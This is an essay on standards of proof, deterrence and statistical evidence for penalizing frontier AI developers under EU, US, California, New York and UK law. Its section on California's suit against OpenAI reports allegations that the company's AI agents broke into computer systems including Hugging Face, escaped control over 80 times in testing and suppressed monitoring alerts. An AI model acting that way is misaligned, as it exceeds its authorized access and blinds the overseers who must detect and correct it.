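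In a case about training compute, the judges would have to decide whether the estimate was accurate, reliable and took account of all the relevant data. They could reject a finding because the Commission never measured its method's error rate, or because two supposedly separate estimates shared an assumption about utilization. Judges may be reluctant to go that far on technical questions, and it is still uncertain how much they will rely on the Commission's experts.

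### The American default

In the United States, a preponderance of the evidence is normally enough for a civil penalty. The leading case on agency proceedings is *Steadman v. SEC* (1981). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had barred a mutual fund manager from much of the industry for fraud. He argued that the agency needed clear and convincing evidence because the sanctions were severe and the evidence of intent in such cases is circumstantial. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments and read the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs formal hearings at federal agencies, as requiring only a preponderance.

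Under *Steadman*, an AI developer would have difficulty arguing that statistical evidence requires a higher standard of proof. The developer could still challenge the evidence itself, for example by showing that the base rate of violations was too low for a positive test to make a violation more likely than not.

The Constitution requires clear and convincing evidence when the government threatens certain especially important interests. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the state wanted to confine a man indefinitely in a mental hospital. The Supreme Court held that a preponderance of the evidence was too low a standard, because a mistake would harm the patient far more than the state. It did not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, in part because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might seldom meet that standard. The Court has also required more than a preponderance to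 deport people and to end parents' rights over their children.

In *E.M.D. Sales v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute over overtime pay, the Supreme Court reaffirmed that preponderance of the evidence is the default standard in civil cases. A higher standard applies if a statute or the Constitution requires it, or in rare cases when the government takes unusually coercive action against an individual. Fines against companies are not in that last category, so a court is unlikely to adopt a higher standard for AI penalties on its own, though Congress or a state legislature could.

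The standard for an order shutting down a developer is less clear. California courts require clear and convincing evidence to revoke a doctor's licence, because the doctor has spent years earning it, but they have accepted a preponderance of the evidence for a food processor's licence. If AI developers needed a licence to train large models, it would probably resemble the food processor's licence more than the doctor's.

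The standard of proof determines how far a compute estimate must exceed a legal limit to establish a violation. Suppose that 95% of estimates fall within a factor of two of the truth, and that every order of magnitude of run size seemed equally plausible beforehand. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, any estimate above the limit then makes a violation more likely than not, so a preponderance standard requires no margin. Clear and convincing evidence, at the judges' average of 73.4%, requires an estimate of at least 1.25 × 10²⁶. Proof beyond reasonable doubt, at 90.1%, requires about 1.6 × 10²⁶. If most developers are known to stay under the limit, the estimate needed under each standard is higher.

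### "Substantial evidence" on review

In American law, "substantial evidence" is usually a standard of review, the test a court applies to a decision someone else has already made, rather than a standard of proof. The agency decides whether a violation is more likely than not, and a court hearing the appeal decides whether a reasonable person could have reached the agency's conclusion on the evidence in the record.

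Suppose an agency hears two experts on the size of a training run and decides that the run probably exceeded the limit. Even if the judges on appeal think the probability is only 40%, they must uphold the finding if a reasonable person could have preferred the agency's expert. This makes the agency's decision much more important than in the EU system, where judges are supposed to examine the facts closely for themselves.

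The Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* (2024) that judges must interpret statutes independently rather than defer to an agency's reading, even a reasonable one. On appeal, a court might therefore accept an agency's estimate of how much compute a developer used to generate synthetic data but reject its view that such compute counts towards the limit.

### The right to a jury

*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) limits which cases an American agency can decide itself. The SEC had fined a hedge fund manager and his firm $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Supreme Court ruled that they were entitled to a jury trial under the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees juries in many federal civil cases. It reasoned that the penalty was meant to punish and that the accusation closely resembled fraud under the common law.

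Agencies can still impose some fines after *Jarkesy*, which left *Atlas Roofing* (1977) standing. In that earlier case, the Court allowed an agency to impose penalties for breaking workplace safety rules because Congress had created new duties unknown to the common law. If Congress created a federal AI regulator, a company accused of lying about a safety evaluation would have a strong claim to a jury. The claim would be weaker for a company accused of exceeding a compute cap, because the common law never had such a rule.

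Lower courts soon disagreed about how broadly the ruling applied. In 2025, one federal appeals court struck down a $57 million fine that the Federal Communications Commission had imposed on AT&T over customers' location data. Two others upheld similar fines against Verizon and T-Mobile, reasoning that a company could refuse to pay and have a jury trial when the government sued to collect. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the dispute in January 2026.

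The standard of proof is still a preponderance of the evidence when there is a right to a jury, but jurors, rather than an agency, must understand the evidence. An agency can employ statisticians and hear many similar cases, while jurors will usually be encountering likelihood ratios and false positive rates for the first time.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The main American laws aimed at frontier developers are state laws, and the Seventh Amendment does not bind state courts. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its civil penalties apply only to developers that exceed 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, including later fine-tuning, and have annual revenue over $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can sue for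 a penalty, and the maximum is $1 million per violation.

SB 53 does not set a standard of proof for these penalties. California's Evidence Code makes preponderance of the evidence the default in civil cases, and in *People v. First Federal Credit Corp.* (2002), a state appeals court applied that default to civil penalties for deceptive business practices. SB 53 mentions clear and convincing evidence only in its whistleblower protections. If an employee shows by a preponderance that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

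*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53's approach as trusting developers to design and disclose their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. Most violations would leave documentary evidence. For example, a court can check whether a company published its framework. Statistical evidence becomes important if a company denies having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, or if it reports a suspiciously high score on a safety test it promised to run.

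A false statement does not violate SB 53 if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A company that published an excellent safety score could therefore have a defence if none of its staff had noticed before publication that the model had recognized the test.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, does not take effect until January 1, 2027. It will allow the attorney general to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. New York's courts also apply the preponderance-of-the-evidence standard in ordinary civil cases. Illinois has adopted a similar framework, according to Ziosi.

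### California's suit against OpenAI

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, 2026, opened the office's first major case over the behavior of AI agents. The case rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and doesn't appear to rely on SB 53. It concerns the July attack on Hugging Face and later incidents in which OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized access to computer systems.

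According to *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), the state accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements about safety, developing powerful models without adequate safeguards, and creating a danger to the owners of connected computers. The state also asks the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged practices, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. SB 53 is not among the laws on Vinyas's list.

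Older laws have some advantages for the state. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a statement can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to deceive. The nuisance claim lets a court order OpenAI to remove a continuing danger, while SB 53's main sanction is a fine.

The $2,500 penalty is much smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but the total depends on how the court counts violations. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on more than 240,000 violations at $1,250 each.

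The complaint makes its allegations "on information and belief", meaning that the state believes them but does not know them first hand. That is enough to start a lawsuit, but at trial the state must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence. A judge will probably decide the unfair competition claims without a jury, since California's Supreme Court ruled in *Nationwide Biweekly* (2020) that defendants have no right to one when the government seeks penalties under this law.

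The opening allegations rely heavily on OpenAI's own statements. The attorney general contrasts the company's public assurances about monitoring with its later account that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) adds that the state cites a company disclosure that internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

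With such admissions, the state does not need a statistical test to show that the incidents happened. The parties are more likely to dispute whether OpenAI could have foreseen them and whether its public statements were misleading. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

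The attorney general also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If so, the number of violations may remain uncertain even if the state proves that some occurred.

Other states are suing mainly over alleged harm to the company's users. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI separately in October, with partly identical complaints (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Florida, which sued in June, is seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The rules on penalties, and on whether a jury hears the case, vary by state, so similar evidence could lead to quite different results.

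A state that wants to change a company's behavior quickly can seek a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until trial. California's Supreme Court made these orders easier for public bodies to get in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983). If a law expressly allows injunctions and the government shows a reasonable probability of winning, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. Like the EU's interim measures, a preliminary injunction requires less proof than a final penalty.

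### One civil standard in the United Kingdom

British regulators can act against AI developers under general laws, such as competition and data protection law. The usual standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, and it is the same however serious the accusation. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, settled this in *Re B* (2008), a case about whether a man had sexually abused his stepdaughter. Lord Hoffmann said there is only one civil standard and that serious allegations do not need something close to criminal proof, as some lawyers had concluded from earlier judgments.

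Judges may still consider how likely the event was in the first place. Baroness Hale gave the example of an animal seen in Regent's Park in London. It is more likely to be a dog than a lion if it is on a lawn where people walk their dogs, but it may well be a lion if it is beside an open lions' enclosure at the zoo. She saw no necessary connection between how serious an allegation is and how unlikely it is.

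Her reasoning amounts to using a base rate. If 2% of developers commit a violation, the evidence must have a likelihood ratio above 49 to make a violation more likely than not. If only 0.5% commit it, the ratio must exceed 199. Proving the rarer violation takes stronger evidence even though the standard stays at 50%. But a serious violation may also be common, in which case its seriousness gives the developer no extra protection.

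In *Napp Pharmaceutical Holdings v. Director General of Fair Trading* (2002), the tribunal applied the civil standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, to a competition penalty, even though it accepted that the penalty was criminal for human rights purposes. Because of the presumption of innocence, it required "strong and compelling" evidence and gave the company the benefit of any doubt. Napp had sold morphine tablets to hospitals at very low prices while charging much more for those that patients took at home. The tribunal upheld the main findings and cut the penalty from £3.21 million to £2.2 million.

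In *JJB Sports* (2004), the tribunal that decided *Napp* explained that "strong and compelling" describes the evidence needed to persuade it, and does not create a separate standard. *Napp* is therefore consistent with *Re B*, even though a company that gets the benefit of any doubt might seem entitled to win when the probability that it broke the law is 55%. At least in theory, a British regulator could win with a weaker case than the European Commission would need. The difference may be small in practice, because a tribunal that starts from the presumption of innocence is unlikely to be satisfied by a single test with uncertain error rates.

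A company fined by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority can appeal to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which decides the case on its merits and can hear expert witnesses itself. A developer would have a much better chance of correcting a mistaken compute estimate there than in an American court that reviews an agency's decision for substantial evidence.

| Regime | Standard of proof | Decision-maker | Maximum penalty |
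|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Not stated; probably a firm conviction, as in competition cases | European Commission, with review by the EU's courts | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US federal agency proceedings | Preponderance | The agency, or a jury where *Jarkesy* applies | Depends on the statute |
| California's SB 53 | Preponderance, by default | State court | $1 million per violation |
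| California's Unfair Competition Law | Preponderance | Judge without a jury | $2,500 per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Preponderance, by default | State court | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| UK competition law | Balance of probabilities, with strong and compelling evidence | Competition and Markets Authority, with a full appeal to a tribunal | 10% of worldwide turnover |

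## Setting the threshold: error costs and deterrence

A legislature can choose a standard of proof other than the courts' default, and an agency that relies on a statistical test has to pick a cutoff for it. Economists have two ways of making that choice. They can weigh the harm of wrongful penalties against the harm of missed violations, or they can consider how the cutoff will change what developers do. The two methods can lead to opposite cutoffs for the same test.

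### Minimizing the cost of mistakes

Let C1 be the cost of penalizing a compliant developer, C2 the cost of letting a violator go, and p the posterior probability of a violation. A penalty is a mistake only if the developer complied, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. Letting the developer go has an expected cost of p × C2. The penalty is the cheaper choice when

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If a wrongful penalty and a missed violation are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is the preponderance standard. Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) says that courts and textbooks usually defend that standard on the grounds that a mistaken civil verdict is no worse for one side than for the other. If a wrongful penalty is nine times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold is 90%, which is what the surveyed judges said proof beyond reasonable doubt requires. If a missed violation is four times as bad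 as a wrongful penalty, the threshold is 20%. A flag from the test in the first worked example meant a 62% probability of a violation, which would justify a penalty at the 20% threshold but not at the 90% one.

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the cost of a wrongful penalty and the cost of a missed violation. Kaplow points out that multiplying both by ten leaves the threshold unchanged, although lawyers often say that high stakes call for stronger proof. A heavier fine raises the first cost, and a more dangerous violation raises the second.

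The 20% threshold troubles lawyers because a developer just above it is about four times as likely to be innocent as guilty, yet would still be found to have broken the law. The formula also requires less proof for more dangerous violations, whereas the English judge Lord Denning said in 1950 that graver crimes need clearer proof. British civil courts now apply the same standard however serious the allegation, but neither view supports lowering the standard for the worst violations.

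Low thresholds are common in medicine. Kaplow notes that a cheap and safe vaccination can be worthwhile for someone with less than a one in a thousand chance of catching the disease. He thinks this reasoning suits decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a drug or allow a merger. An order to pause a training run would be such a decision, since it can prevent the harm. A fine comes after the violation and cannot undo it, so its main use is to influence what developers do beforehand. The error-cost formula leaves out that influence.

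### Fines that have to outweigh the gain

The economic theory of deterrence goes back to Jeremy Bentham in the 18th century, and Becker revived it in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that people break a rule when they expect to do better by breaking it than by doing something else. For a company that cares only about expected profit, a fine deters if it is at least

fine = gain / chance of punishment

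It takes a fine of €200 million to deter a developer that would gain €100 million from a violation and has a 50% chance of being punished. Polinsky and Shavell's survey *law, public enforcement of* (2008) instead sets the fine at the harm to others divided by the chance of punishment. A company facing that fine breaks the rule only if it gains more than everyone else loses.

If deterrence depends only on the fine multiplied by the chance of punishment, a government can save money by catching fewer violators and fining them more. Becker saw that this might have a limit, because judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high. Raising the maximum fine may therefore lead courts to require stronger evidence.

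The simple formula assumes that nobody punishes a company that complied. The economist Ivan Png added that possibility in 1986. Let q1 be the chance that a violator is punished, q0 the chance that a compliant company is punished, and F the fine. A rule then deters only if

(q1 − q0) × F ≥ gain

Polinsky and Shavell explain that missed violations and wrongful penalties both weaken deterrence. Missed violations reduce the expected fine for breaking the rule, while wrongful penalties reduce the advantage of obeying it, because a company that may be fined even if it complies has less to lose by violating it.

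A hypothetical developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million under the EU AI Act and would gain €100 million from a violation. The regulator audits half of all developers and can choose between two cutoffs for its test. The strict cutoff flags 30% of audited violators and 0.1% of audited compliant developers, while the looser one flags 60% and 3%, respectively. The regulator imposes the full fine on every developer it flags.

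| | Strict cutoff | Looser cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a violator is fined (q1) | 15% | 30% |
| Chance that a compliant developer is fined (q0) | 0.05% | 1.5% |
| Expected fine for a violator | €90 million | €180 million |
| Expected fine for a compliant developer | €0.3 million | €9 million |
| Difference | €89.7 million | €171 million |
| Deters a gain of €100 million? | No | Yes |

The strict cutoff protects compliant developers almost completely, but a developer that cares only about money will still cheat. The looser cutoff makes cheating unprofitable, at an expected cost of €9 million to each compliant developer.

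A regulator with more than two cutoffs to choose from could deter this developer at less cost to compliant ones. In this example, deterrence requires the test's power to exceed its false positive rate by at least 33.3 percentage points (€100 million divided by half of €600 million). The difference is 29.9 points at the strict cutoff and 57 at the looser one. If a cutoff between them had 38% power and a 0.3% false positive rate, it would deter this developer and cost each compliant one only €0.9 million on average. The looser cutoff would still be necessary to deter developers with more to gain, up to €171 million.

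Loosening the cutoff further eventually weakens deterrence. A test that flagged 70% of violators and 40% of compliant developers would have a 30-point gap and deter no better than the strict cutoff. If deterrence were the only aim, the regulator would loosen the cutoff until the next step raised the false positive rate by as much as it raised power. Kaplow derives this result in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* (2011).

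### Where the two methods disagree

Suppose that 2% of developers are in violation. At the strict cutoff, 86% of the developers fined would be violators, compared with only 29% at the looser cutoff. The looser cutoff adds another 30% of all violators and another 2.9% of all compliant developers, so only 17% of the added cases would be violations. That is below the 20% threshold, so the looser cutoff fails the error-cost test even when a missed violation is four times as bad as a wrongful penalty.

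The totals also favor the strict cutoff. Among 10,000 audited runs, 200 of them violations, the strict cutoff misses 140 violators and wrongly fines about 10 developers, while the looser one misses 80 and wrongly fines 294. If each missed violation counts as four error points and each wrongful fine as one, the strict cutoff scores 570 and the looser one 614.

This calculation assumes that there would be 200 violations under either cutoff. If the looser cutoff led half of those developers to comply, the regulator would miss 40 violators and wrongly fine 297 developers. The score would be 457, making the looser cutoff the better choice. This score still understates the benefit of deterrence, because it leaves out the harm done by violations that the regulator catches and fines.

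Deterrence also changes the posterior probability by changing the base rate. If the looser rule worked so well that the base rate fell to 0.2%, only about 4% of the developers fined would be violators. If the strict rule deterred so few that the base rate rose to 20%, nearly 99% of those fined would be violators. A regulator that judged its rule by the share of correct findings would therefore prefer the strict rule, even though it had failed to deter violations. Kaplow gives the extreme case, in which a system with perfect deterrence and a few mistakes never makes a correct finding, because there are no violators.

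### Kaplow on chilling

Kaplow argues that the best standard of proof, which he calls the burden of proof, depends on how changing it affects both harmful and harmless acts. A weaker standard deters more harmful acts, but it also chills harmless ones, meaning that people give up lawful and useful activities for fear of being punished by mistake. The right cutoff is the point where loosening the standard slightly would do as much good through deterrence as harm through chilling.

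The deterrence effect is the product of the rise in the expected fine for a violation, the number of potential violators whom that rise would deter, and the net harm each would have caused. The chilling effect is the product of the rise in the expected fine for compliant conduct, the number of lawful projects that are only just worth that risk, and the value lost when a developer drops one.

In the example, moving from the strict cutoff to the looser one raises a violator's expected fine from €90 million to €180 million and a compliant developer's from €0.3 million to €9 million. Kaplow treats potential violators and lawful developers as separate groups, so the change deters violations worth between €90 million and €180 million to the violator, but also deters lawful runs worth between €0.3 million and €9 million to the developer.

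Suppose loosening the cutoff deters two violations, each worth €135 million to the developer and costing other people €500 million. The net benefit of deterring them is 2 × (500 − 135), or €730 million. Suppose it also leads developers to drop 40 lawful runs worth an average of €5 million, a loss of €200 million. The looser cutoff is then better. If each violation would have cost other people only €200 million, the net benefit would be €130 million and the strict cutoff would be better. The test and its error rates are the same in both cases. The calculation does not use the probability that a flagged developer is guilty, which is why Kaplow says that the best cutoff could correspond to any posterior probability.

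Kaplow objects to treating error costs as fixed. The cost of a false positive depends on how many lawful projects it discourages and what they were worth, and he argues that both change with the cutoff. A regulator therefore can't settle on a cost ratio such as nine to one first and work out the cutoff afterwards.

Stricter proof can lead to more wrongful penalties, because it lowers the risk to each developer and so encourages more of them to train near a limit. Suppose 10 developers are willing to do so with a 3% false positive rate, and 40 with a 1% rate. If the regulator audits them all, the expected number of wrongful penalties rises from 0.3 to 0.4 under the stricter standard.

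Kaplow's *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* finds that the best rule also depends on whether cases come from random audits, routine monitoring or investigations that start only after somebody has noticed harm. When investigations follow harm, deterring a violation also spares innocent companies an inquiry. This applies to a regulator that investigates a developer only after an incident, such as a break-in by the developer's AI agents, but not to one that audits compute records at random.

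The theory's weakness is that it requires information nobody has, such as how many developers would gain between €90 million and €180 million from breaking a compute limit, or how many lawful runs a 1.5% risk of a fine would stop. Kaplow admits that these facts are hard to establish, but replies that a preponderance rule requires nearly all of them too, because the base rate depends on how many people the law deters and chills. He is right, but courts can and do hear evidence about one developer without first modelling the industry.

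### Fairness to the wrongly punished

Under the looser cutoff, 71% of the developers fined have done nothing wrong. Many people would reject such a rule however well it deterred, because they think punishment must be deserved. Kaplow deals with this view mainly in a footnote. He counts only effects on people's welfare, and he cites earlier writers, including the mathematician Laplace, who observed that innocent people suffer from unpunished crimes as well as from wrongful convictions.

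That reply has some force for AI companies. A wrongful fine on a company with a €20 billion turnover does much less harm than a wrongful prison sentence, and the victims of a dangerous violation would be innocent too. But a fine rests on a public finding that the developer broke the rule, and a regulator that thinks the chance of this is 29% would be announcing a finding it believes is probably false. The regulator would also lose in court, because 29% is below every standard of proof that current law applies to such fines.

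*Deterrence vs Judicial Error* suggests that legal systems may differ in how they weigh deterrence against judicial error. In its model, rules like those of the common law, with a lower standard of proof, work best when incentives matter most, while a higher standard, like that of continental Europe, is better when a society gives more weight to avoiding mistakes for their own sake. The firm conviction that EU courts require in competition cases is an example of the higher standard.

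A regulator bound by a high standard of proof can still improve deterrence by auditing more developers. In the example, auditing 56% of developers instead of 50% would allow the strict cutoff to deter a violation that would gain a developer €100 million. With 30 developers, that means about two more audits. Kaplow describes a trade-off between the two approaches, because audits cost money and weaker proof deters more lawful conduct. Here, two extra audits seem worth paying for to keep the expected cost to a compliant developer at about €0.3 million instead of €9 million.

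Png had a different remedy, which, according to Chakraborty and McAfee's *Let the Punishment Fit the Crime*, corrects for both kinds of error with a subsidy as well as an additional penalty. Although a parliament seems very unlikely to approve it, paying €9 million to every developer at risk, guilty or not, would offset the expected cost of wrongful fines under the looser cutoff without making cheating more attractive.

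### Reputational loss

A company found in violation can lose customers, staff and investors as well as paying the fine. Suppose these losses come to €200 million, bringing the total penalty to €800 million. The strict cutoff then deters after all, because 14.95% of €800 million is about €120 million. The expected cost to a compliant developer is only €0.4 million.

Kaplow says that adding reputation to his model would not change it much. Reputation does, however, give one reason for stricter proof. Customers punish a company because they believe the finding. If most findings were wrong, customers would have good reason to ignore them, and the regulator would lose the deterrence that reputation adds. With the looser cutoff, customers might start ignoring findings after only a few companies had proved their innocence.

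### Caps on fines

A higher fine lets a regulator demand stronger evidence without losing deterrence. If the law allowed a fine of €700 million in the example, the strict cutoff would deter the violation, and the expected cost to a compliant developer would be €0.35 million. Kaplow concludes that the risk of punishing innocent people can be an argument for heavier penalties, as long as the standard of proof rises with them.

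The cap in the EU AI Act prevents this. With fines capped at 3% of turnover and a 50% chance of an audit, the strict cutoff deters a €100 million gain only if the developer's turnover is at least €22 billion. The looser cutoff works from about €12 billion. Below €6.7 billion, no cutoff works, because the expected fine would be too small even if audits were always correct. A new laboratory with a very capable model but little revenue could easily fall into this group. The 10% cap in EU competition law would let the strict cutoff work from €6.7 billion.

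California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A company that stood to gain $100 million from a single violation would go ahead even if punishment were certain, unless it feared for its reputation or faced other legal claims. Lowering the standard of proof would not deter that company, but it would lead to more wrongful penalties.

### Harm that no fine can repair

Becker preferred fines to prison because fines compensate victims and use few resources, but he accepted that fines alone are not enough when the harm exceeds what the offender can pay. A developer whose model helped someone cause a catastrophe might owe far more than the company was worth, and bankruptcy would limit its losses.

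Punishing the dangerous act instead of the resulting harm partly solves this. Polinsky and Shavell compare fining a company for storing chemicals in a substandard tank with fining it after the tank bursts. The fine for the tank can be lower because it only has to match the expected harm. Compute limits and rules on safety evaluations work this way, since a developer can break them without hurting anyone.

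The fines may still be too large to collect. Suppose a violation carries a 1% chance of causing €100 billion of damage, so the expected harm is €1 billion. If a violator has a 30% chance of punishment, as with the looser cutoff, the fine would have to be €3.3 billion, more than five times the maximum for a company with a €20 billion turnover. For violations like this, a regulator gains more from the power to stop a run early than from fining the developer on weaker evidence afterwards. A low threshold is also much easier to defend for stopping a run, because that decision is about future conduct.

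### Lawful runs close to the limit

Speed limits mainly worry drivers close to the limit, and Kaplow suggests looking only at them when measuring how much a speeding law chills lawful driving. For a compute limit, the equivalent group is developers with lawful runs just below it. If the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP has practically no chance of being mistaken for a violation.

The table applies the same fine and audit rate to the guard bands worked out earlier for a hard cap of 10²⁵ FLOP.

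| True training compute (FLOP) | Expected fine, no guard band | Line at 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Line at 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10²⁴ (compliant) | €79 million | €3 million | under €1 million |
| 10²⁵ (at the limit) | €150 million | €15 million | €3 million |
| 1.5 × 10²⁵ | €262 million | €93 million | €36 million |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | €293 million | €187 million | €107 million |

Without a guard band, a developer planning a lawful run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could save about €70 million in expected fines by cutting it to 5 × 10²⁴. It would make the cut unless the extra training was worth more than that, and the effective cap would be about half the official one. Polinsky and Shavell cite earlier work by Craswell and Calfee on this kind of excessive caution, in which people take more care than the law requires so that they aren't wrongly found in violation.

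With the line at 2.3 × 10²⁵, a lawful developer is unlikely to be fined, and one that doubles the permitted compute still faces an expected fine slightly larger than the €100 million it would gain. But a developer that exceeds the limit by half faces an expected fine of only €36 million. This trade-off is reasonable if the danger grows with the size of the run, because the violations that remain profitable are the less harmful ones. If a run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ is nearly as dangerous as one of 2 × 10²⁵, the regulator should either use the lower line and accept deterring more lawful runs, or set a lower official limit.

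Deterring lawful training is less of a concern when crossing the threshold only triggers duties, as in the EU. A developer near 10²⁵ FLOP that fears a mistaken fine can notify the Commission and carry out the required evaluations without shrinking its run. The fear then burdens it no more than those duties do, so the regulator can use a narrower guard band than it could under a hard cap.

More accurate measurement strengthens deterrence and reduces the risk of fining lawful developers. With records precise enough to lower the stricter line from 2.3 × 10²⁵ to 1.37 × 10²⁵, the expected fine for a run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ would rise from €36 million to about €228 million, and the expected fine for the lawful run of 8 × 10²⁴ would be around €10,000.

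## Whether statistical evidence alone can justify a penalty

A threshold based on the harm that errors cause allows a penalty whenever the probability of a violation is high enough, regardless of the kind of evidence. But many lawyers and philosophers think that even a high probability can be insufficient if it comes only from facts about a group the accused belongs to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes the best-known examples. In the gatecrasher case, 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid. Nobody issued tickets, and no witness can say who paid. The probability that a randomly chosen spectator did not pay is therefore 50.1%, which is more likely than not. If that were enough, the organizer could sue all 1,000 and win every case, including those against the 499 who paid. In the blue bus case, a bus hits a color-blind woman, and there are no other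 witnesses. The Blue Bus company owns 80% of the buses in town, and Red Bus owns the rest. Most people feel that Blue Bus should not lose the case on that figure alone.

The bus example comes from a real accident. In 1941, a bus in Winthrop, Massachusetts, forced a driver to swerve into a parked car. She could not say whose bus it was, but the Rapid Transit company had the only franchise for a bus line on that street. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld a verdict for the company because a private or chartered bus could also have used the street. The court accepted that the mathematical chances perhaps favored the driver somewhat, but said this "was not enough" because a preponderance of the evidence required "actual belief" that the company's bus was responsible. The evidence included no percentages, so the ruling does not show how the court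 would have treated a figure of 80% or 99%.

Courts are reluctant to rely on statistical evidence alone, yet they readily accept other evidence that is no more reliable. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares evidence that a company owns 70% of the buses with testimony from an eyewitness who identifies buses correctly 70% of the time. A court would normally accept the testimony and reject the market share evidence, although the risk of error is the same.

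### Three explanations

Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) suggests that people find the evidence in such cases inadequate because it has no causal link to what the accused did. In her example, a taxi causes a crash, and six of the ten taxis in town belong to Red Cab. That proportion neither caused the accident nor resulted from it. Testimony that the taxi looked red would have a causal link, because the taxi's being red would explain the testimony. Proof that Red Cab's drivers had been at a drunken party that evening would also count, because the party could have caused the accident.

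Thomson accepts statistical evidence that is causally linked to the alleged wrong. Suppose a company's workforce has a very different racial composition from the local population, and a rejected applicant sues for discrimination. An intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection, so the figures are evidence about this employer. She admits that a causal link need not make guilt more probable. She argues that it matters because a jury relying on bare proportions can be right only by luck, and imposing liability that way seems unjust.

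Enoch and his colleagues use a different test, called sensitivity. Evidence passes if the court would probably not have it were the accused innocent. If the bus had belonged to another company, a reliable witness would probably not have named Blue Bus, but Blue Bus would still have owned 70% of the buses.

They distrust group statistics because convicting people on them undermines deterrence, not because they think courts should care about sensitivity for its own sake. Suppose 98% of a crowd have not paid and courts convict on that basis. A man deciding whether to buy a ticket knows that he will be convicted either way, so the threat of conviction gives him no reason to buy one. In Png's formula, the chance of punishment is the same for violators and for those who comply, so no fine, however large, will deter anyone.

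In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, Martin Smith would allow a finding of guilt or liability only if an error would call for an explanation. If an eyewitness wrongly identifies a bus as Blue Bus's, there must be some explanation, such as a lie, a hallucination or a rival's bus with the wrong logo. If the evidence is only that Blue Bus owns 90% of the buses, and the bus came from another company, nothing needs explaining. A court could apply Smith's test alongside a probability threshold.

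Smith also criticizes the sensitivity test. A witness might have a grudge and be ready to blame Blue Bus whatever she saw. Her testimony is then insensitive, but a court that doesn't know about the grudge does nothing wrong by accepting it. Evidence can also be sensitive and still seem inadequate for a conviction. In Smith's looting example, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop, 99 of them without paying, and the police stop one man, Joe. If Joe stole on impulse and would otherwise have left without a television, the evidence against him is sensitive, but convicting him on the 99% figure still seems wrong. Whether the evidence is sensitive depends on what Joe actually did, which is what the court has to decide.

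### The cost of refusing good statistics

The strongest reply is that courts make more mistakes when they refuse reliable evidence. Suppose Blue Bus causes 800 of 1,000 accidents like the one in the blue bus case. A court that always holds the company liable is wrong 200 times, while a court that never does is wrong 800 times. Enoch and colleagues ask which criminal justice system a parent would choose for their children, one that convicts only on philosophically respectable evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge.

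This reply is convincing for a single case in which nobody could have found better evidence. It works less well as a general rule, because Blue Bus would pay for all 1,000 accidents and Red Bus for none, leaving Red Bus with little reason to drive carefully. Better evidence is also often available. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites scholars who argue that a court should be suspicious when a party that could be expected to produce more evidence offers only a statistic. That argument applies strongly to a regulator that can demand a developer's records, since one that has only an industry average has probably not looked very hard.

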